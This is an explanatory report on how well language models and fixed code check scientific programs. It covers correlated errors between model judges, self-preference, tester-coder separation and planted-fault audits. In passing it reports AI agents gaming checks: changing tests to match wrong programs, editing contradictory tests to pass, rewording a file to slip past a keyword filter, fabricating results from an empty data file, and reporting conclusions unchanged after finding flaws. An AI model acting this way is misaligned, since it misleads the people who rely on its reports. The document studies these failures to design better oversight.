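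A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or information. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might have improved both scores, and it is hard to know which would have improved more.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference. Its labels come from reviewers' scores for soundness, which is narrower than overall value. The reviewers had the papers with their results, but the judging model reads only the proposal, so a wrong verdict may reflect missing information as well as poor judgement.

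### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for using checkers rests partly on the idea that testing a solution takes less work than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In 1971, Stephen Cook helped make this idea precise. Computer scientists now call the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly NP. Most of them believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

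Calibration is also harder to do than to check. An optimiser may run an SEIR simulator thousands of times to find rates that fit the data, but anyone can check the fit by running it once with those rates. Other claims about a simulator are much harder to check. One run in which the population changes proves that the program has a fault, but no single run can prove that it has none. There is also no short test that settles whether an epidemic model is good enough to guide booster policy.

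Cook's theory also concerns the effort a computer needs, while the designer of a pipeline wants to know how accurately a language model reads. Researchers call the relevant quantity the generation-verification gap. Yuda Song and colleagues defined it formally in *Mind the Gap* (2024), as the improvement a model achieves by using its own verdicts to filter or reweight its outputs. When the verdict is simply accept or reject, the gap follows from the value of a PASS. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that the model accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Then

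gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f) − p

= p(1 − p)(a − f) / (pa + (1 − p)f)

If half the outputs are correct, and the model accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, filtering raises the share that are correct from 50% to 82%, a gap of 32 points. If the model instead accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the share rises only to 53%. If it accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, the gap is zero, however good the model is at producing answers. The gap also shrinks when nearly all outputs are correct, because there is little left to improve.

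The logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues used are clearly easier to check than to solve, because the rules specify exactly what to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's revisions improved its solutions to these puzzles but not its answers to multiple-choice reasoning questions, where checking an answer often means working it out again.

The material models that Tacke and colleagues studied are closer to an epidemic simulator, and there the value of self-inspection depended on the language model. When Kimi K2.5 inspected its own work, the material models it approved were more likely to satisfy every constraint than those it rejected. Claude Opus 4.7's approval did not distinguish better material models from worse ones. Opus 4.7 is not necessarily a worse inspector in general, because it wrote so few faulty models that it had little to find, and the faults that remained may have been the ones it was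 least able to detect.

*TASTE* also tests this, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and was one of the judges. Its verdicts on them were no better than chance, so the model had no measurable gap on this task, and using its verdicts to select proposals would not have produced a set that the experts liked more.

The strongest evidence for optimism about model judges is their progress on questions with right answers. The best models on JudgeBench made few errors even with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and their verdicts hardly changed when the order of the answers was swapped. But a high score on JudgeBench does not prove that checking an answer is easier than producing one, because a judge may solve the problem itself and then choose the answer that matches. Such a judge is useful on problems it can solve but fails on those that are too hard for it, where an independent check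 would be most valuable.

The evidence against relying on model judges includes near-chance scores on *TASTE*, missed errors in citations and data, and false alarms about mathematics in papers. The results on citations and data are the most relevant to simulators. In both cases, the models were good at detecting obvious errors but bad at detecting plausible ones, and a generator that writes fluent, sensible code will tend to leave plausible errors. *TASTE* is weaker evidence against judges of simulators because it tests preferences between proposals, while most questions about code are closer to questions of correctness.

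Whether checking is easier therefore depends on what the judge is asked. Deciding whether a booster campaign could prevent 71% of deaths takes much of the knowledge needed to build the model. Suggesting an input that would expose a fault takes less. For example, if the vaccine has no effect, all three booster policies should give the same number of deaths. Running the simulator with that input then tests whether the fault is real. This can remove many false alarms, but it can't help with faults that the judge doesn't flag.

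## Do a model and its checker make the same mistakes?

A model and its checker often make the same mistakes. When one language model writes both a scientific program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both. Using a second model helps, but different models also make many of the same errors, so a second PASS is usually weaker evidence than it seems.

### How much a second checker adds

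Suppose two judges review the same epidemic models, and each accepts 20% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the wrong models. If they always make the same errors, both accept 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. In general, the share that both accept is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

where f is the false acceptance rate of each judge and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the share that both would accept by coincidence. The second is the extra share due to errors they have in common. With f = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the two judges both accept 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the wrong models, three times as many as independent judges would.

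The better the judges, the more a given correlation matters:

| Each judge accepts | Both accept, independent errors | Both accept, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Requiring two PASS verdicts also blocks more of the correct models. If each judge rejects 10% of them, the requirement blocks 19% when the judges' errors are independent and 14.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

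A generator and its checker can also make the same mistakes. A checker's error rates depend on which generator's work it checks, and it may accept far more wrong scientific models from a generator that shares its errors.

### When the code and its tests share an error

The most detailed evidence on scientific code comes from finite element analysis, which divides an object into small elements to calculate, for example, how a plate bends under a load. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) adds 17 harder tasks to FEM-Bench, including some on metals that deform permanently and structures that vibrate. Fifteen language models wrote programs for these tasks and, separately, tests for such programs. The models had five attempts at each task and could not run any code.

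A program succeeded if its output matched a reference program's on a fixed set of inputs. Hamdi and colleagues kept FEM-Bench's rule that each test must accept correct code and reject code with known faults.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
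| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 models at writing programs but only eighth at writing tests. On one plate-bending task, all five of its programs were correct and none of its tests worked. None of GPT-6 Astra's five programs was correct on a task about shape functions (the formulas that describe how displacement varies within an element), but all its tests worked. The prompt described what each test should examine, so these scores don't measure whether a model would produce the right tests without those descriptions.

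Six of the models also worked as agents, which could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. In 1,020 runs they submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the reasons the agents' own checks missed the errors into six kinds, and a run could have more than one.

| Why the agent's checks failed | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh |
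| The agent treated general properties as proof | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on checks such as the symmetry of a matrix, and its program also failed on a distorted mesh |
| The tests and the code shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in its program and in its expected results |
| The agent changed a test to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong program |
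| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula, and the untested version gave negative values for a quantity that cannot be negative |
| The tests were too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna tolerated errors larger than the displacement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The two most common kinds are weaknesses in the tests, which a more thorough set from the same model might have fixed. The 28.5% is the direct evidence that a model and its tests make the same mistakes. More tests based on the same misreading would also have passed. Suppose a scenario says that half of exposed people become infectious within four days. An agent that mistakes this for an average of four days will set σ to 0.25 per day instead of 0.17, and will write a test that checks for 0.25.

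These shares describe only failed submissions. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested them just as narrowly, so the 73.1% does not show how much poor coverage raises the risk of failure.

Three language models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, each labelled every failed run. They gave identical sets of labels to 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, decided the other 145. The first three models had a multi-rater kappa of 0.73 on whether the tests and code shared an error. Hamdi and colleagues reviewed more than 20 runs by hand to write the label definitions, and they caution that the models may still have misclassified some runs.

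### A tester that cannot read the code

These failures led Hamdi and colleagues to try separating the writing from the testing. A coder agent writes the program, and a tester agent, running on a different model, decides when to submit it. Both read the task description, but they keep separate conversation histories.

The tester can run a compiled version of the program but cannot read its source code, so it has to work out the expected results from the task description. It reruns all its tests on each new version, although it may rewrite or remove a test. The coder receives written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. The system submits a program only when it passes every test and the tester approves it.

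In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to model a rubber-like material, and its results matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra then tested the program with other loads and meshes, and it failed seven of 15 tests. Fable corrected one error, which left four failures. Astra then moved the object's whole boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it but did not, and Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed the benchmark and all 27 tests Astra had written by then.

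Hamdi and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that three attempts at the same task all succeed.

| Setup | All three attempts correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, without running code | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, without running code | 79.4% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 84.7% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 88.8% |

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of a separate tester. The pairs could run and revise their code, but Hamdi and colleagues never ran Fable or Astra alone with the same tools. In the simpler of the two agent setups, such tools raised the score of Claude Opus 5 from 65.9% to 77.1%, but not that of GPT-5.6 Luna. The pairs also used more computation than a single attempt, and Hamdi and colleagues leave a comparison with equal computation to future work. They also developed the design after studying failures on the same 17 tasks.

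The testers still approved 16 wrong programs in 170 runs. Fifteen of them came from the shape-function task and a plate-bending task that required the coder to write the same functions. In the earlier experiment, every test that Fable and Astra wrote for the shape functions succeeded, but as testers each approved a wrong program in four of five runs. The known faults in the benchmark may have been easier to detect than the coders' actual mistakes, or the testers may have done worse because they now had to decide for themselves what to test. Either way, separating the roles did not remove a weakness that both models had.

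Other evidence also supports hiding the source code from the tester. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that language models often repeat the faults in generated code when they write tests for it. Tests written after faulty code detected far fewer faults (14%) than tests written independently. However, a tester that can only run an epidemic simulator cannot look through its code for a forbidden arrow.

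### An agent with instructions to object

Giving agents different roles does not make them independent if the same model plays every role. *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Tian and Zhang, 2025) demonstrates this. The experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was long out of date by 2026, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models, but it is still useful because it compares teams with different members on the same work.

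The study tested seven teams on four tasks about the deformation of a square plate, with 40 runs per team and task, or 1,120 in all. Every team had a Coder, which wrote the program. The other possible members were an Executor (ordinary software that ran the program and returned the output), a Critic, a second identical Critic, and a Rebuttal agent instructed to think differently from the Critic.

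In the failed runs on the first task, the Rebuttal agent endorsed the Critic 39 times out of 43. In 16 cases the Critic had reported an error in correct code, and the Rebuttal agent agreed in 14 of them, so a developer reading the conversation would have seen two agents report an error that did not exist.

The second task required moving one edge of the plate sideways. The results for the teams with an Executor were:

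| Team | Runs that solved the task, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Coder and Executor | 0 |
| Coder, Executor and Critic | 6 |
| Coder, Executor and two Critics | 4 |
| Coder, Executor, Critic and Rebuttal | 10 |

With only a Coder and an Executor, every program ran but none solved the task. Once a program ran without errors, the Coder had little reason to change it. Tian and Zhang conclude that adding a second, redundant Critic does harm, because it tends to repeat the first Critic's approval and end the discussion early. Their transcripts support this explanation, but a difference of two runs in 40 could easily be chance.

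The team with the Rebuttal agent did best on this task. The agent made five substantial suggestions, all right after the Executor reported an error. Its instructions to disagree had little effect until it had a definite failure to explain.

On the two hardest tasks, a few programs produced pictures that looked right. All of them used a wrong formula for stress, and no team noticed.

### Do judges favour their own work?

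A judge may also be too lenient towards text it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported this in three language models. All three could distinguish their own text from other text more than half the time. Further training that made a model better at recognising its own text also made it favour that text more, which suggests that the recognition causes the preference.

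Later work found a simpler explanation for most of the effect. Suppose a judge gets a mathematics question wrong, then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one from another model. It may choose its own answer because it can't solve the problem, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a third model and asking the judge to choose again. They defined self-preference as

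probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

| Judge and task | Chose its own wrong answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 29.6% | 1.0 point |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments remained. Larger models tended to keep more of it.

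The reason for this preference matters less to someone who needs a reliable checker than to someone studying bias, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer 54% of the time is a poor judge of that answer either way. The control shows that having a different model write the answer is often not enough to make the judge reliable. On the mathematics questions that Qwen2.5 72B had got wrong itself, it still chose the other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time.

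Evidence on newer models is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced this preference, so hiding them would have achieved little. A judge can favour its own answer without recognising it, because the training that led it to the answer also leads it to rate that answer as correct. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle risks to children, found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient towards models from their own family.

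A checker from another model family is still the safer choice on the available evidence. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from their own family, and solutions from other families. Checking across families was often the most useful. Stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking other models' solutions, because they tended to accept solutions that resembled their own reasoning.

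### Different models, similar errors

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so choosing a checker from another company does not guarantee that it makes different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

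| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

People would show some of this agreement too, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

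Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as correct. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company. This is a concern for EpiAgent, whose smaller checking model comes from the same company as its planner. Judges also underestimated models stronger than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

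Programs written separately by language models can also share mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a manual analysis of about 650 partly correct programs. On some problems, separately written programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In one case, many of them counted step by step instead of using a direct formula, so they all failed the tests with large numbers. Faults also clustered by model. On another problem, one small model wrote 11 of the 34 partly correct programs. Two separately written epidemic simulators could therefore produce the same wrong results.

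The strongest models tested as judges shared the most errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two checkers gives a similar ratio. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, two judges would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

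Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of this correlation, because accurate judges will all disagree with them. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors on 5% of pairs, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among weaker judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels matter less.

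The three judges that first classified the failed finite element runs were newer models from the same three companies. Their agreement on 104 runs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people working separately would be.

### What a panel of judges gains

A common way to express this loss is the effective number of votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

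k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.5 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

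Kohli compared the majority verdict with the best single judge on four sets of questions:

| Questions | Best single judge | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 95.5% | 92.7% |

The panel was never clearly better than its best member and was worse on three of the four sets. But a developer needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best, and without them, using a panel at least avoids the risk of choosing the worst one. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference to the correlation between judges, and asking them to reason step by step increased it. Using judges from different companies didn't help much either, because the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different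 model families.

Weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. On the 400 pairs from RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found:

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six strong models and five small ones | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

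The mixed panel had the largest number of effective votes because strong and weak models rarely made the same errors (the correlation was only 0.07). But the weak models made many more errors, and the three strong models were more accurate without them. On a second set of questions, about the safety of chatbot answers, the strong models were less accurate and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A developer would therefore have to test both kinds of panel on labelled examples of the actual task.

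Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) audits juries made of repeated votes from a single model. The error correlation between votes was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs, the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

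That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that is right less than half the time should not gain from voting. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Yang and colleagues' predictions of their juries' accuracy are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically wrong by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation between votes were typically wrong by less than one point. Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than independent votes would have done.

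The largest changes in the audit came from debate, in which two judges read each other's arguments before deciding. When Qwen3 1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 32 points between the first round and the final decision, but GLM-5.1 scored 90% on the same pairs without debating. The software also counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first answer and did not record how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore do not credit the gain to debate.

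Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the first set, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the nine judges' errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, since many of the sentences were ambiguous. Disagreement was more informative, because the judges' majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one judge dissented. A split vote on an epidemic model is therefore a good reason to look at it more closely.

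## Which checks belong to code, to language models and to people?

Fixed code and language models both miss faults, so people have to do some of the checking. Human time is usually the scarcest resource, and designers have so far made very different choices about where to use it and who may stop a result from being released.

### Separate roles for one language model

*Rosetta* (Sankaralingam, 2026) describes a system that leaves almost all checking to language models. The system reads a research paper about computer hardware and writes a specification, a Python program that predicts the hardware's performance, and an explanation in plain English. No agent evaluates its own work. One agent drafts the specification, and another compares it with the paper and either approves it or returns a critique. A third agent checks that the program's code matches the specification. A fourth checks that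 the program derives performance from physical quantities, such as memory bandwidth, and not from the results it is supposed to test. Each cycle of drafting and review allows up to three rounds. The whole process runs three times, and a selector agent picks the best version.

Independent hardware researchers scored Rosetta's output for 12 well-known papers from 1 to 5. The specifications scored 4 or 5 on ten papers and the programs on nine. The researchers found minor invented facts on four papers and no significant ones. They had no access to the original simulators, so their scores are expert opinions. Six research groups also tried Rosetta on their own unpublished work, and one compared the results with its simulator. Rosetta correctly predicted that the hardware used little of its memory bandwidth, but it was wrong about how often data would be found in the cache. It predicted a speedup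 of 9.2 times, while the group's paper reported 22.8. In a larger test on 78 papers, 56% of the results reached the top tier for insight, but Rosetta's own selector gave those scores.

Sankaralingam's evidence for pairing generators with reviewers consists of single runs in which a reviewer caught a mistake. Sankaralingam did not run a controlled comparison, which would use the same model on the same papers with and without separate reviewers. All the agents run on Claude Opus 4.5, so a reviewer has different instructions from the generator but the same knowledge.

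One error shows the limits of this arrangement. A specification listed a component that a comparison chip does not have. Three rounds of critique missed the error, and the first code reviewer then passed the program because it matched the specification. Sankaralingam reports that the selector chose a sound run instead, yet the program given to the human evaluator lost marks for the same error.

### Checking what agents produce

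*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes a pipeline that relies less on its agents' reasoning and checks what they produce. The pipeline analyses observations from an X-ray space telescope and writes new analysis programs, called tools, when it needs them. Zhou designed it in response to failures that other researchers had found in scientific agents.

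One such failure is fabrication. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven language models on 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly, such as analysing a data file with column headings but no data. The correct response was to stop and explain the problem. Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 16% of the 231 runs and other unreliable work in a further 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from the empty file and wrote a maintenance schedule for machines that did not appear in it.

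In a follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to complete the task, and the models disclosed synthetic data more often but used it almost as much. The share of runs with undisclosed synthetic data fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but according to Zhou's summary, the share with any synthetic data fell only from 57.1% to 55.6%.

Agents also often ignore their own reviews. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of language model and agent software on 100 research tasks. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In one run, the agent noticed that its baseline was broken and still opened the abstract with a claim that depended on it, although the fix took one line.

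A language-model judge with access to the agents' files assigned these labels. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, its agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a judge that read only the transcript. The first judge also had a detailed rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in labels for self-review than in labels for faults that leave direct evidence in the files, so the 82.5% figure is uncertain. They suggest the system could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim.

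A third failure is that models game the checks. Zhou describes a set of programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the instructions, so a program that followed the instructions would fail. The strongest model still passed the tests on 54% of the tasks, for example by editing them.

The pipeline's first checkpoint covers new tools. Checking only the final results of a task is not enough, as *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) shows, because a faulty tool comes to light only if a task that uses it fails. An agent in that benchmark wrote 222 tools, and all but seven of them failed on every input kept back for testing. Zhou's pipeline therefore checks each tool separately:

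1. Fixed code runs the tool's tests twice and requires the same outcome both times. It also checks the tool's structure and scans it for phrases such as "fake data" and "placeholder".
2. A language model from a different provider than the author's reads the code. It judges whether the tool does what the request specified and whether the tests are adequate.
3. If both approve, agents can use the tool. Otherwise the coding agent revises it, with up to five submissions by default.
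4. A person decides whether to promote the tool to a trusted collection.

At the second checkpoint, fixed code checks the numbers in a report. It accepts a number only if it appears in the recorded output of an approved tool or in the original request, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. It rejects numbers from web pages, failed runs, synthetic data or improvised calculations. Under a similar rule for epidemic models, an agent could report 71% fewer deaths only if that figure appeared in the simulator's saved output.

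This rule establishes where a number came from, not whether it is right. A faulty tool can produce a wrong number that is properly recorded, and an agent can copy a number from the wrong line. The code also doesn't check whether a cited paper contains the number.

The pipeline reproduced 14 published measurements to within three standard errors, but its values for all ten measurements of the degree of polarisation were lower than the published ones. The pipeline reported this pattern but did not find the cause. A related paper traced it to how the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections. In another analysis, the pipeline did not detect that absorption had distorted two of the observations behind a strong correlation. Each number had a valid origin, so finding the problem required knowledge of astrophysics.

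### Planting faults to test a checker

Zhou tested the first checkpoint by planting 65 faults in copies of the tools, one at a time. Another 69 changes had no planted fault and served as controls.

| Planted fault | Number | Stopped by code | Stopped by the language model | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong result, with a test that exposes it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
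| Wrong result, with a test that misses it | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing files or descriptions | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Faults designed to evade the code | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The code rejected none of the 69 controls. The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 40 of them, a false rejection rate of 58%. Most of its objections were to real weaknesses in the tests or code, so many of these rejections were too strict rather than baseless.

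When Zhou switched off either of two code checks, the language model caught every fault that the missing check would have stopped, so neither was needed to detect them. Both are still worth having because they take little compute and always give the same verdict on the same submission, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave different ones.

A check written in code can also be easy to satisfy. In one session, such a check rejected a test file for containing the word "synthetic", and the coding agent reworded the text. The lead agent had earlier said that no test should generate its own data. This one still did, and the language-model reviewer approved it.

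Catching 46 of the 47 planted faults probably overstates how well the reviewer detects errors. Eleven of the faults came from objections that other GPT reviewers had raised during earlier analyses, so models related to the tested reviewer had already caught the same kinds of error. A fairer set would also include faults that a person found after the reviewer had approved the work.

Planting faults works best when the checker cannot tell which items contain them. Dong and Chen planted 43 faults in *CrossAudit* (2026) to compare reviewers from two vendors, but a later audit of their files found a flaw in the blinding. They concluded that the two vendors' reviewers interpreted the same rules differently, but had no evidence that either was better.

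A developer of epidemic models could start with a simulator that experts trust and make one faulty change in each copy, such as entering a weekly rate as a daily one. Zhou's design suggests making two versions of some faults. One version has a test that exposes the error, to show whether the code check works. The other has a test that misses the error, to show whether the language model catches it anyway. The set also needs harmless changes, to measure false rejections, and somebody should check that each rejection of a faulty copy names the planted fault.

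The developer can use the same set again when a provider replaces the model behind the checker, because a new model can change how likely a PASS is to be right even if the rest of the pipeline stays the same. Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 faults that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. Suppose half of all submitted tools are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol would accept only 42% of the correct tools on any one submission, but about 95% of the tools it passed would be correct. A reviewer that caught 31 faults and rejected no controls would accept every correct tool, but only 75% of the tools it passed would be correct.

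Retesting is fairly cheap. All the experiments with planted faults cost $259 in total, less than the pipeline's most expensive analysis ($377). A retest is also needed when the generator is new.

### A second reading of translated programs

Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) show in *More with Less* how much a weak first check can miss. They used three language models to translate scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing code for parallel processors. The first stage accepted a translation if it compiled, ran without a reported error and did not print a failure message. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, then read the original program and the translation's output and applied stricter criteria.

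Of 999 translations, about 700 passed the first stage. The second check rejected 117 of these, or 17%.

| Reason for rejection | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder code | 31 | The program filled its output with zeros |
| Numerical error | 28 | An image program produced errors of up to 255 |
| Skipped verification | 25 | The program printed PASS after the comparison with a reference had been removed |
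| Wrong parameters | 12 | The program used 0.3 where the test specified 0.001 |
| Memory or indexing error | 9 | The program ignored one dimension of the data |
| Other | 12 | The program used one random seed per thread instead of one per element |

Shen and colleagues do not report that anyone checked the second verdicts by hand. They say the second check found no false negatives, but this only means that it accepted nothing the first stage had rejected. That result does not show how many correct translations the second check rejected or how many wrong ones it accepted.

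DeepSeek V4 Flash was also one of the three translators, so it could have been lenient towards its own work. The published counts show no sign of this. DeepSeek rejected about 24% of its own translations that had passed the first stage, compared with 15% of GLM-5.2's and 11% of Kimi K2.7 Code's. But its translations may have contained more errors, so the counts cannot rule out leniency.

The judge also gave each verdict a confidence score, and Shen and colleagues suggest that people inspect the least confident verdicts first. Only 57 of the 999 scores were below 0.8. Inspecting those first would be an efficient way to find mistakes if low confidence indicates error, but nobody has tested whether it does here. Checking a random sample of confident verdicts, including both accepted and rejected translations, would be a better test.

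A language model is useful for discovering such faults, and code can often then check for them in every later translation. For example, code could compare a translation's numerical output with the original program's and flag output that contains only zeros.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input, because it derives a general statement step by step, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step is valid. The checker rejects an invalid argument however persuasive it is, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

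In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. For one library, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That conclusion doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, but a reader still has to notice what it leaves out, such as larger inputs, programs with several threads, and whether the library computes the right answer.

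A proof that an SEIR epidemic model conserves its population would hold equally well with σ and γ swapped. To rule out that error, the developer would have to state which rate belongs to which flow, and an expert would have to confirm that the assignment matches the scenario. No proof can establish how long people with a new disease stay infectious, because that has to be measured.

### What people still supply

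A proof checker has to be given a statement to prove, just as a language-model judge has to be given criteria. In *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them*, Shin, Bridges and colleagues (2026) make writing the judge's criteria the scientist's main job. Their system, AgentBuild, builds agents for scientific work. They tested it on Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a crystal model until it reproduces a measured X-ray pattern.

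The scientist writes a rubric with 11 criteria, a series of practice cases from easy to hard with reference reports, and a guide to the procedures. Fixed code scores three of the criteria, such as whether the agent identified the right crystal phase, and a language-model judge scores the other eight. A language model rewrites the agent's instructions and tools until the agent passes, but it cannot change the rubric, the practice cases or the judge's instructions. The agent must reach every threshold on every current case before it gets a harder one.

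On the hardest case, the agent produced a plausible fit but failed because it had adjusted parameters outside the permitted procedure. A model with more adjustable parameters can fit the data better without being more accurate. A check on the fit alone would have passed the agent's result, and the violation was caught only because a scientist had written down a rule about method.

The two kinds of check disagreed on another case, which Shin and colleagues had kept out of the building process. Code gave a score of 1 on all three of its criteria, while the judge gave at least 4 on all of its own. Shin and colleagues attribute the low scores to how the agent presented its results rather than to the analysis. They may be right, but the scores alone couldn't confirm it, so somebody had to examine the report.

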